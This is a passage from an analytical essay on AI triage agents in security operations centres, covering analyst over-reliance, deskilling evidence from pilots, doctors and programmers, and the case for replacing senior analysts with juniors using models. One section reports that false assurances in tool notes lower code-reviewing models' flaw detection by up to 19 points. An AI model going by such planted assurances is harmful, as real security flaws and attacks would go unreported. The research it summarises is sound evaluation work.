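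Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of participants with the agent reached the right conclusion on the first alert, compared with 68% of those without it. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The advertised "22–29% more accurate" is the difference in percentage points. Participants with the agent were also 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

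Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the unaided groups 86% and 81%, which would cut the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's figures are more likely to be right because they match its headline. Dropzone AI sells the agent and supported the project, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says that its own researchers did the analysis and that the company did not influence the content.

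The study is good evidence that a working agent helps people investigate. It can't measure over-reliance, because an analyst who copied a correct answer scored as well as one who checked it.

In a field study summarised by Thurner and colleagues, Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at a single centre sent to a language model over ten months, or only about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mainly wanted help understanding things such as an unfamiliar command, and seldom asked for a high-stakes decision. This limits the scope for over-reliance, though a wrong explanation of a command could still lead an analyst to dismiss an attack. The scope for over-reliance is much greater when an agent delivers a verdict on every alert.

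*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in a university's SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as tier 1 analysts and built an agent that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. Six experienced analysts then used the agent on real cases of their choice, and the researchers compared 108 of its drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

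The analysts kept most of what the agent wrote. The median similarity between draft and final report was 96.7%, and they kept the draft's text word for word in 35 reports. They changed the verdict in 36 cases, a third of the total, but the published totals imply that 34 of those changes made the verdict milder, usually from "uncertain" to "benign". The other two changed "uncertain" to a more serious verdict. Analysts left all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts unchanged.

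All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated them, so the study can't show whether the analysts missed an attack. Many of the milder verdicts were probably improvements, because the analysts had context that the agent lacked. For example, students at this university often set up network tunnels that look suspicious to an outsider.

Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the concern about over-trust. One analyst asked the agent where a suspicious domain name had come from and found that the agent had invented it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the analysts were experienced staff using an experimental tool. Near the end, one of them was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," and they may become less careful if management formally approves the tool.

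The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou had earlier timed themselves on eight alerts and measured a saving of about 40% (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*). Neither figure separates the time saved by quicker searches from the time saved by less checking.

In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) saw staff at a multinational company move from scepticism to regular use of AI tools over six months. They also describe an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Analysts who accept such drafts without editing them will therefore sometimes file reports with those errors.

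### Confidence and measured detection

Infosecurity Magazine reports that 92% of the 500 security professionals and leaders surveyed by the automation vendor Swimlane were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. In Bono's trial, however, 54% of analysts caught a wrong dismissal.

The findings on confidence and detection come from different people doing different tasks, and nobody seems to have measured both in the same analysts. In the Cloud Security Alliance study, which comes closest, participants with and without the agent rated their confidence almost the same, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of those without it reached the wrong conclusion. Virtualization Review takes the equal ratings as a sign that the agent didn't create false assurance. The ratings also suggest that analysts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

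A model's apparent confidence can also mislead people. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts judged emails or network traffic, both alone and with a language model. The model improved their results overall, but they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. Each person judged only two or three examples with the model's help.

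### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to have analysts record their own decision before they see the agent's. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced over-reliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, suggests that it does not eliminate it. The pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own.

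The experts reversed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these the AI corrected a mistake, and in 38 it led them to abandon a correct answer. Those 38 are 7% of all assessments, which understates how often wrong AI advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. All the experts gave their own estimate first, so the study can't show how much that step helped.

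No one appears to have tested this remedy on security analysts. It would cancel most of the agent's time savings, since analysts would have to investigate each alert themselves. A centre could use it only for alerts about its most valuable systems and for the random 5% of alerts suggested earlier for measuring accuracy. Centres should at least avoid interfaces that make agreeing with the agent the easiest choice, such as Elastic's one-click closing.

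### Evidence that analysts can check

Explanations can increase over-reliance by making a wrong answer more persuasive. But the research that Liu and Gao summarise suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation for AI triage advice on 24 analysts and graduate students. They chose correctly 65% of the time with only a confidence bar and 71% with a short written explanation. Accuracy was 78% when they could see what would change the verdict, for example that the alert would matter less if the address weren't on a threat list. It was 82% with a confidence bar and an explanation they could open.

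Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations without questioning them. The ranking is useful for designers, but participants spent only about 20 seconds on each alert, and Rajhans doesn't report separately how well they did when the advice was wrong. Rajhans also works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

The analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study wanted screenshots of the pages the agent consulted. At first the agent pasted search results into its report as text, and analysts used it on only three cases in about four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software capture an image of each page, which the model couldn't fake because it could only write text. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the agent on almost half of the centre's cases.

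Reviewers can easily confirm from a screenshot that a result is real, but not that the agent searched for the right thing. A screenshot of an empty page from the VPN logs is genuine even if the agent typed the wrong user name. When the agent dismisses an alert, a control search would be more useful evidence. For example, the agent could show that the same query finds the employee's VPN sessions from last week. If it finds none, the reviewer can tell within seconds that today's empty result is unreliable.

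### A second model as reviewer

Some centres may prefer to have another model check the dismissals, since it doesn't get tired. Liu and Gao tested something similar by giving notes from an analysis tool, some of them false, to models that look for security flaws in code. False assurances that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check.

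If this carries over to alerts, a second model that reads the agent's reassuring summary is likely to agree with it, much as Bono's analysts did. Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the model which claims had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. Another model's gain was smaller and could have been chance. A reviewing model should therefore get the agent's factual claims one at a time, with access to the logs, before it sees the verdict.

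### Blind samples and limits on workload

A centre can test its own reviewers as Bono did. It stages an attack, attaches a false "harmless" verdict, and puts the case in the normal review queue without telling the reviewers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls these exercises "reliance drills". If reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between 38% and 62%, which is precise enough to show whether the 92% confidence is justified.

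The drills may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. The centre should keep running them, because a catch rate measured during a month of drills may fall once they stop.

Reviewing fewer dismissals gives people time to investigate each one. Spending 30 seconds on each of the example agent's 9,500 daily dismissals takes 79 hours. The same time would allow five minutes for each of the riskiest 950. If those 950 include half of the missed attacks, the smaller review finds more attacks as long as reviewers are more than twice as likely to spot one in five minutes as in 30 seconds. That seems likely, because five minutes is enough to repeat a search or two, but nobody has tested it with security analysts.

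### Tired analysts and unread alerts

Analysts also make many mistakes without agents, which is an argument for relying on agents anyway. The control group in Bono's trial missed 21% of phishing emails, and 58% of the emails it called malicious were harmless. In the Cloud Security Alliance study, the thoroughness of unaided participants fell by 29% from the first alert to the second, compared with 16% for those using the agent. The alliance attributes this to fatigue. The second alert may instead have been harder to document, though that wouldn't explain why thoroughness fell less among the agent's users.

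People can also make a good system's results worse. Bono's analysts overruled 12% of the agent's correct "phishing" verdicts. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people working with an AI mostly scored below the 80% that the AI achieved alone.

In the vendor surveys described earlier, centres also left between 28% and 63% of alerts unread. Suppose analysts read 60% of alerts and catch 79% of the attacks among them. If the unread alerts are just as likely to be real, the analysts catch 47% of all attacks. If an agent instead read every alert and escalated 70% of the attacks, and analysts confirmed 88% of those, the centre would catch 62%. Such a centre could gain from a fairly mediocre agent even if nobody reviewed the alerts it dismissed. The advantage disappears if the analysts are good at choosing what to read. If the alerts they open contain 80% of the attacks,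 they catch 63% without the agent.

An agent's mistakes are also more likely to repeat than an analyst's. An agent that searches the VPN logs with the wrong user name format will make the same mistake for every employee, whereas two analysts may search differently, so one can catch what the other missed. Reviewers should therefore check a few dismissed alerts from every detection rule, including rules that rarely fire, because one careful check can expose a fault that affects hundreds of alerts.

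## Do analysts lose skills when agents do the routine work?

Reviewers are more likely to notice that an agent searched for the wrong user name if they have run such searches themselves. If agents take over that work, people may become worse at checking it. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that exercises it. In a SOC, it could take three forms:

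- Experienced analysts get out of practice at investigating alerts by hand.
- Newcomers never learn how to do it.
- Everyone learns different skills, such as instructing an agent and checking its reports, instead of the old ones.

An experienced analyst who loses skills might regain them with some practice, while a newcomer who never had them would have to learn from scratch. Losing these skills matters only if analysts still need them, for instance to check the agent's work or to keep working when it is offline.

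### What routine alerts teach

Junior analysts have usually learned the job through repetition. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* describes how they see the same phishing email dozens of times, until they know what normal looks like and notice when something is different.

At the university centre that Banstola and colleagues studied, the agent called 26 alerts "uncertain" that analysts then closed as harmless. Fifteen of these came from students' network tunnels. The analysts knew from experience how common these tunnels were, but none of the agent's tools could provide that information.

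Analysts need to see many cases to build this kind of knowledge. An analyst who has seen ten such alerts, all harmless, can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of them are attacks. After 200 harmless alerts, that limit falls to 1.5%. But analysts seldom find out when they have wrongly closed an alert, so they can also learn from repetition to ignore a real attack.

An agent changes which alerts analysts see. In the example centre with 10,000 alerts a day, an analyst who reads 32 alerts in a shift would see an attack alert about once every 31 shifts. If the agent with 90% recall filters the queue first, the same analyst would see one about every second shift and get much more practice at recognising attacks. However, the remaining harmless alerts are the ones odd enough for the agent to escalate, so a newcomer would see very little ordinary activity.

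Analysts also learn less from routine alerts as they repeat, and the thousandth login from the company VPN teaches them almost nothing. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 report by the security vendor Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said manual or reactive tasks were holding back their careers. A centre may therefore be able to automate most routine alerts without analysts learning much less, as long as each newcomer still works through enough of them.

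### What analysts say about their own skills

In August and September 2026, Swimlane surveyed 500 security staff in Britain and the United States at organisations that already use AI. According to TechCentral.ie, 62% said AI was helping them develop their security skills and 24% said it was limiting them. Nearly six in ten said it had created new opportunities to practise strategic decision-making, which fits the idea that analysts are learning different skills.

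Job satisfaction had improved for 92% of analysts who said AI helped their skills and 91% of those who said it limited their skills, so a manager can't use satisfaction to tell who is learning. Help Net Security points out that a satisfied analyst may be growing into a senior investigator or may just be enjoying a lighter workload.

The 62% is also weak evidence that skills improved. Analysts who close more alerts with an agent's help may feel more capable even if they could not close those alerts alone. Newcomers who have never worked without an agent have nothing to compare with, and may not know what they have failed to learn.

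Self-reports can also understate what people have learned. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a trial with students, found that access to AI raised their test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge.

No published study seems to have tested how well SOC analysts work without AI before and after a period of using it. The trials described earlier measured only how analysts perform with an agent's help. The best measurements come from other kinds of work.

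### Bainbridge's argument, and pilots

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her main examples were industrial plant operators. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the others to the operator, who must also take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but has less practice for them, because the machine does the everyday work.

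Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

Much of this applies to a SOC. The agent closes the obvious VPN login cases and leaves the ambiguous ones to people. Banstola and colleagues offered their agent only to analysts with at least six months' experience, who had learned to work without it. Most analysts at that centre are students who stay for one or two years. If newcomers got the agent on their first day, within about two years hardly anyone there would have worked without it. An analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues predicted a generation of staff who rely completely on language models, and compared this to how few people can still read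 a conventional map.

The argument is weaker where analysts still investigate many alerts. Bainbridge's operators might spend weeks watching an automated plant, whereas analysts in the example centre would still have about 509 escalated alerts a day. The skills analysts are most likely to lose are those they need only for alerts that the agent nearly always closes.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, although many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly a landing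 approach by hand. Those with less recent practice, such as long-haul captains, generally flew it less precisely.

An analyst's work is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than steering it. If the results from pilots carry over, analysts would remember how to write a search but get worse at deciding what to search for next. But 16 pilots is a small sample, and airlines require regular simulator checks, while most analysts have no equivalent.

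### Doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. After the centres began using AI routinely, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before.

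This would be a serious loss if AI caused it, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the patients differed between the periods, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) adds that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain some of the drop.

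The decline was also steeper at centres that started with higher detection rates. That could mean the most skilled doctors had the most to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats such findings as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

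| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the experienced doctors' data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study is possible. AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

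The less experienced doctors' results are even harder to interpret. The last period came about 17 months after the first on average, and some of these doctors might have improved in that time anyway, so if AI had slowed their learning, the result could look like no change. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

Pedersen and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline might therefore be temporary. Analysts who use an agent every day and lose it during an outage would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, so a loss of skill that disappears after a few months could still matter.

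A change in cases can also easily look like a loss of skill. In the Norwegian data, doctors found these polyps in 56% of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in 30% of those who came with symptoms. If 20 patients in every 100 moved from the first group to the second, detection would fall by about five points with no change in skill. A SOC would have the same problem, because once an agent removes the easy alerts, the ones left for people are harder, and an analyst's accuracy could fall even as their skill improved.

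Doctors still carry out the whole colonoscopy when they use AI, but analysts don't see the alerts that an agent closes by itself, so they lose more practice than the doctors did.

### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence on learning comes from randomised trials, which are better at separating the effect of AI from other changes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

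The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. AI users finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been due to chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. This is worrying for security, because people who review an agent's work have to find its errors.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal.

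| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
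| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The groups are small and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

Participants in the trial took a quiz straight after about half an hour of learning. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, so the results apply more to learning an unfamiliar tool than to starting a career. They are probably a fair guide to what happens when an analyst first sees a new type of log and has an agent explain or investigate it. They can't show whether the gap would persist after six months on the job.

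In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later quiz, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which might account for much of the difference. An analyst who approves an agent's report in 30 seconds has even less time to commit its details to memory.

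Some of the drop in performance after AI is removed may come from reduced persistence rather than lost skill. In a reading experiment with 168 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems without it, while those who never had it solved 89%. The AI users also skipped more problems. A single session is too short for reading skills to fade, so some of them had presumably become less willing to try.

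### Agents as teachers

The main reply to these worries is that an agent can also teach. It can show every search it ran, explain why each one was useful, and answer a junior analyst's questions at any hour. The best evidence that workers learn from AI on the job comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, and less experienced workers gained the most.

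NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the assistant unexpectedly went offline, workers who had been using it still did better than those who had never had it. This is good evidence that they had learned from it, and it comes from months of real work rather than one session in a laboratory.

The assistant suggested replies, but the workers still handled every conversation and could see whether the customer's problem went away. An analyst would get similar practice and feedback with an assistant that suggests the next search, but not with an agent that closes the alert itself.

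In other trials too, the effect on skills varied with how people used AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 people, in which access to AI raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations of concepts, and those who had AI generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints.

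Busy analysts may rarely ask for explanations they don't need to finish the job, even when explanations are available. Banstola and colleagues streamed every step of the agent's reasoning to the screen and let analysts ask questions. The analysts sent a follow-up message in only 17 of 108 cases, and asked for an explanation in one. They were experienced and may not have needed more, and one said the agent left time for "going more in depth on the ticket".

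Some centres use language models to train analysts. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that new staff now learn the job much faster with an assistant that draws on the company's documents. It writes training material for each skill level, and a badge system certifies what analysts can do. The company uses the assistant mainly at an office in India with high staff turnover. An engineer at another company said that juniors now put their questions to a searchable knowledge base, which leaves senior staff more time for other work.

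Both accounts are credible, but neither measures unaided skill. Faster onboarding might mean that people learn sooner, or that they can start work knowing less. The badge tests could help distinguish these possibilities if analysts take them without the assistant.

Junior analysts who learn from an agent's investigations might also pick up its bad habits. Several of the agents in ALERT-BENCH, for example, dismissed attacks when their searches found nothing. Some of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which makes it risky to let juniors use a model unsupervised. A senior analyst should choose the investigations that newcomers study, and include some that the agent got wrong.

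### Keeping people in practice

The simplest way to counter skill loss is to have analysts work some shifts without the agent. Bainbridge suggested something similar for plant operators. Manual shifts would also show whether the centre could cope with an outage. One manual shift a fortnight would take about a tenth of each analyst's working time and give them some 830 alerts a year. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one of those alerts, on average, would come from an attack. Manual shifts would keep analysts familiar with normal activity but give them almost no practice with attacks.

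Another option is to reserve a share of alerts for people. A panel reported in teiss' *From manual triage to machine speed investigations* (2026) suggested 1%, to keep analysts sharp. In the example centre, that would be 100 alerts a day, or about three full shifts of work. But a centre with 100 alerts a day would reserve only one, too few to keep a whole team practised. Setting a fixed number of alerts per analyst makes more sense. The agent can still triage these alerts, as long as its verdict stays hidden until the analyst has decided.

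Exercises can give analysts practice with attacks that ordinary alerts lack. A centre can reuse the seeded attacks with which it measures its agent, having analysts investigate some of them without help and then telling them the right answer, which is feedback they don't get from routine triage. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a failure they haven't thought of, so exercises should include unfamiliar attacks and incomplete logs rather than repeat last year's incidents.

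None of these measures seems to have been tested on SOC analysts. The programming trials also suggest having newcomers investigate first and use the agent for hints and explanations. The university centre took a more cautious approach by withholding the agent for the first six months, but nobody has measured whether six months is enough.

A centre can find out what works for its own staff by testing them without AI, since their performance with the agent is a poor measure of what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overstated how well they later did on their own. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, argues that two people can produce the same work with AI despite having learned very different amounts, and that tests without AI can help tell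 them apart.

A test of whether analysts are losing skills should use alerts of similar difficulty each time, because the alerts they handle in daily work will change. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes testing doctors by occasionally giving them cases to do without AI and comparing the results with each doctor's starting level. To record that level for analysts, a security operations centre needs to run the first test before it starts using the agent.

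Twenty alerts per person are enough to measure a team's accuracy but not an individual's. If 15 analysts each judge 20 alerts, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% would probably be more than chance. For one analyst, the same fall means getting 14 right instead of 16, which could easily be luck. A large centre could give the agent to half of its analysts three months before the rest, and test everyone just before the rest get it. Comparing the two groups would help to separate the agent's effect from ordinary learning on the job, which the colonoscopy studies couldn't do.

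## Can junior staff with language models replace experienced analysts?

Experienced analysts are expensive and hard to hire, so some employers hope that juniors with a language model can do their work. Khaleej Times' *Optimising budget*, an article about the security company Kaspersky's products, says that AI lets less experienced staff do more and saves money on "expensive hires". The argument needs four premises:

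1. The model supplies the expertise that juniors lack.
2. Juniors can operate it.
3. They notice when it is wrong.
4. The centre can buy in outside experts for the rare cases that are too hard for its own staff.

In a hypothetical example, a centre replaces four experienced analysts, who cost $150,000 a year each, with four juniors at $80,000 each, and pays an outside firm $80,000 a year to be on call. This saves $200,000 a year, but it is worthwhile only if the new team misses few attacks that the old one would have caught.

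### Microsoft's trial with novices

The best evidence that a model can supply expertise, and that novices can use it, is now three years old. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), who worked for Microsoft, tested a security assistant the company sells on 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals that winter. Microsoft (2024) found the novices through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The professionals came from a staffing agency that supplies security workers to large companies, and 110 of them had at least five years' experience.

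A randomly chosen half of each group had the assistant. The test used two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one in which an intruder took over a mailbox, created inbox rules and sent fraudulent emails. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained.

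| Average score | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Professionals without AI | Professionals with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis, out of 5 | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident facts, out of 5 | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Response, out of 5 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| All questions, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in summary, out of 15 | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

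(The scores for the three sets of questions add up to more than the overall score, perhaps because some people skipped a set.)

Novices with the assistant scored 35% higher than novices without it and slightly higher than professionals without it. But employers can give the assistant to experienced staff too, so the relevant comparison is between novices and professionals who both had it. Professionals with the assistant scored only 0.07 points out of 15 higher than novices with it. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the argument that junior staff with the assistant can replace experienced analysts.

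Other results in the table make that comparison hard to trust. Unaided novices included more key facts in their summaries than unaided professionals, and novices with the assistant scored almost a point higher on the response questions than professionals with it. Inexperience is unlikely to explain either result. The trial assigned the assistant at random within each group, but the two groups took part months apart and may have differed in effort or other ways. The professionals also had to work without any of their usual tools.

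Novices with the assistant were an estimated 26% faster than those without it, based on how much longer the others would have needed to reach the same accuracy. In actual time, the others took only about five minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. Novices with the assistant thought it had saved them 38 minutes, so staff estimates are not a reliable basis for calculating savings. By the same statistical method, professionals with the assistant were 23% faster overall but 26% slower on the response questions. Those questions took the least time, and the assistant often took more than 20 seconds to open.

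Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what the assistant could do. They ask whether the assistant is as good at "figuring out what needs figuring out", which is a large part of an experienced analyst's job. For example, a participant who is asked what a script does already knows that the script matters.

The trial also didn't test whether novices notice errors. Nobody planted any, and the model that graded the summaries didn't check for invented claims, so a novice who pasted in a false statement lost no marks for it. Novices with the assistant felt less inadequate than those without it (32 against 52 on a 100-point scale), but they earned only 64% of the available points.

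Ndichu and colleagues class the trial with vendor and preprint evidence, which they rank below peer-reviewed field studies. A current agent would probably help novices more than a 2023 assistant did, but no later trial seems to have compared novices and experts using the same agent.

### Local knowledge

Language models contain a lot of general information about attacks but little about the organisation they are protecting. The SOC manager mentioned earlier, whose model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, could correct it because he knew the backup schedule. A junior analyst in their first month might not know the schedule, and could call the head of IT at 3 a.m. over a false alarm. The Kaspersky article also lists business operations and one-off tasks as context that AI lacks.

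Local knowledge is a weaker argument for experienced staff than it first appears, because it doesn't come with seniority. A junior who has spent two years at a company may know its backups better than a senior analyst who joined last week. A centre can also give the model much of this knowledge in writing, as Elastic did.

Experience matters more when the records are misleading. Suppose an intruder sends stolen files out at 2 a.m., when the backups normally run. According to the notes, large transfers at that hour are harmless, and the model's answer repeats this. To catch the theft, somebody has to think to check whether the destination has changed. An experienced analyst seems more likely to do that, though nobody has tested it.

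Junior staff may also find agents harder to operate than the Microsoft trial suggests. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a survey of 8,000 security leaders, who could each name up to three skills that are hard to find in entry-level candidates. The most common answers were hands-on experience with AI agents (49%) and technical depth (48%). Employers can teach staff to use a particular agent fairly quickly, but technical depth takes much longer to acquire.

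The tools also cost money. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. One poster wrote that even minimal use of Microsoft's Security Copilot could cost as much as a full-time employee. At that price, the tool would cancel much of the saving in the example above.

### Who notices the model's errors

In a survey by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, 72% of security leaders said that AI most benefits senior professionals, who can recognise invented output and correct the model. The other 28% chose junior employees, who can use it to produce work that they otherwise couldn't, according to *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox*. In 2023, when Microsoft and Google introduced their security assistants, S&P Global had thought that such tools could help less experienced analysts build expertise.

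The 72% figure reflects leaders' opinions, not measured performance. Each answer option also included a reason, so a leader who thinks seniors benefit most because they ask better questions would have had to choose the same answer as one who thinks they benefit most because they spot more errors. The survey doesn't contradict the Microsoft trial, because juniors can gain more points on set questions while seniors gain more in work where the model is sometimes wrong.

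A poster in Nath and colleagues' study made up the name of a malware program and asked a model about it, and the model described the program as if it were real. The poster knew the description was false, but a junior analyst who mistyped a real name might get an equally confident description and put it in a report. Ian Molloy, who leads security research at IBM, similarly says in Cisco's report that people without expertise may keep approving whatever an agent recommends.

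However, experienced people also miss errors. In the phishing trial described earlier, 46% of the professional analysts who saw the agent's wrong "harmless" verdict accepted it. Bono also found that analysts with less than a year's experience caught more of the phishing than their seniors did, by eight or nine percentage points. He thinks this is because juniors judge reported emails every day. Recent practice at a task may therefore matter more than years in the profession, at least for simple tasks. Bono doesn't report whether juniors were better or worse than their seniors at rejecting the agent's wrong verdicts, which is the most important evidence for deciding whether juniors with language models can replace them.

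The more often the model makes errors, the more it matters that analysts notice them. Suppose 100 attacks a year reach the team and the model misreads 10. If experienced analysts catch six of those mistakes and juniors catch two, the junior team misses four more attacks a year. If using juniors saves $200,000 a year and each missed attack costs $20,000, the centre still comes out ahead, because the extra missed attacks cost $80,000. If each missed attack costs $1 million, the extra losses are $4 million, which far exceeds the saving.

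With those catch rates and $1 million at stake, the junior team is cheaper only if the model misreads fewer than one attack in 200. With $20,000 at stake, that threshold rises to one in four. Replacing experienced analysts is therefore much easier to justify at a small firm with little to steal than at a bank, and it will become easier at both as models improve. But the calculation depends on the gap between junior and experienced analysts, which nobody has measured.

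### Buying in experts for the hard cases

Outside specialists are often a good choice for work that can wait a day, such as analysing unfamiliar malware, and they may have seen the same attack at other companies. But many centres use outside firms for the first look at alerts instead. The substitution plan leaves the first look to juniors and gives the worst cases to outsiders who don't know the organisation.

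The plan also relies on juniors to recognise hard cases. If ten arise in a year and the juniors recognise seven, the outside experts never hear about the other three. A difficult attack may well look like a routine alert, and the model may have labelled it as one.

Breakout times average about half an hour, so an outside expert who needs an hour to join the call and learn the network will often be too late. When a flaw in widely used software exposes hundreds of companies on the same day, many of them will call the same few firms.

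Buying in expertise also assumes that somebody else continues to employ experts. A single centre can count on that, but the whole industry can't.

### What employers have done

In *Deepwatch layoffs deepen sector trend as firms reallocate to AI*, Gülen (2025) reports that Deepwatch, which sells detection and response services, laid off between 60 and 80 of its roughly 250 staff in November 2025. The chief executive said the company was reorganising to "accelerate our significant investments in AI and automation". An employee who spoke anonymously doubted that the AI work was substantial. Gülen doesn't say how senior the laid-off staff were.

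The Information reports that a large IT company cut half of its security incident response team after automating "grunt work". This is closer to evidence that junior staff with language models can replace experienced analysts, since experienced staff usually handle incident response. But "grunt work" suggests that software took over the routine part of the job, not that junior staff took over the hard part.

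Microsoft dismissed hundreds of its roughly 10,000 security employees in 2026, including at least nine corporate vice presidents, according to Herald Business' *After developers, security is next*. The company shrank its traditional security units and expanded the teams that build AI security products. These changes took place in a product division, so they are weak evidence about who should monitor alerts.

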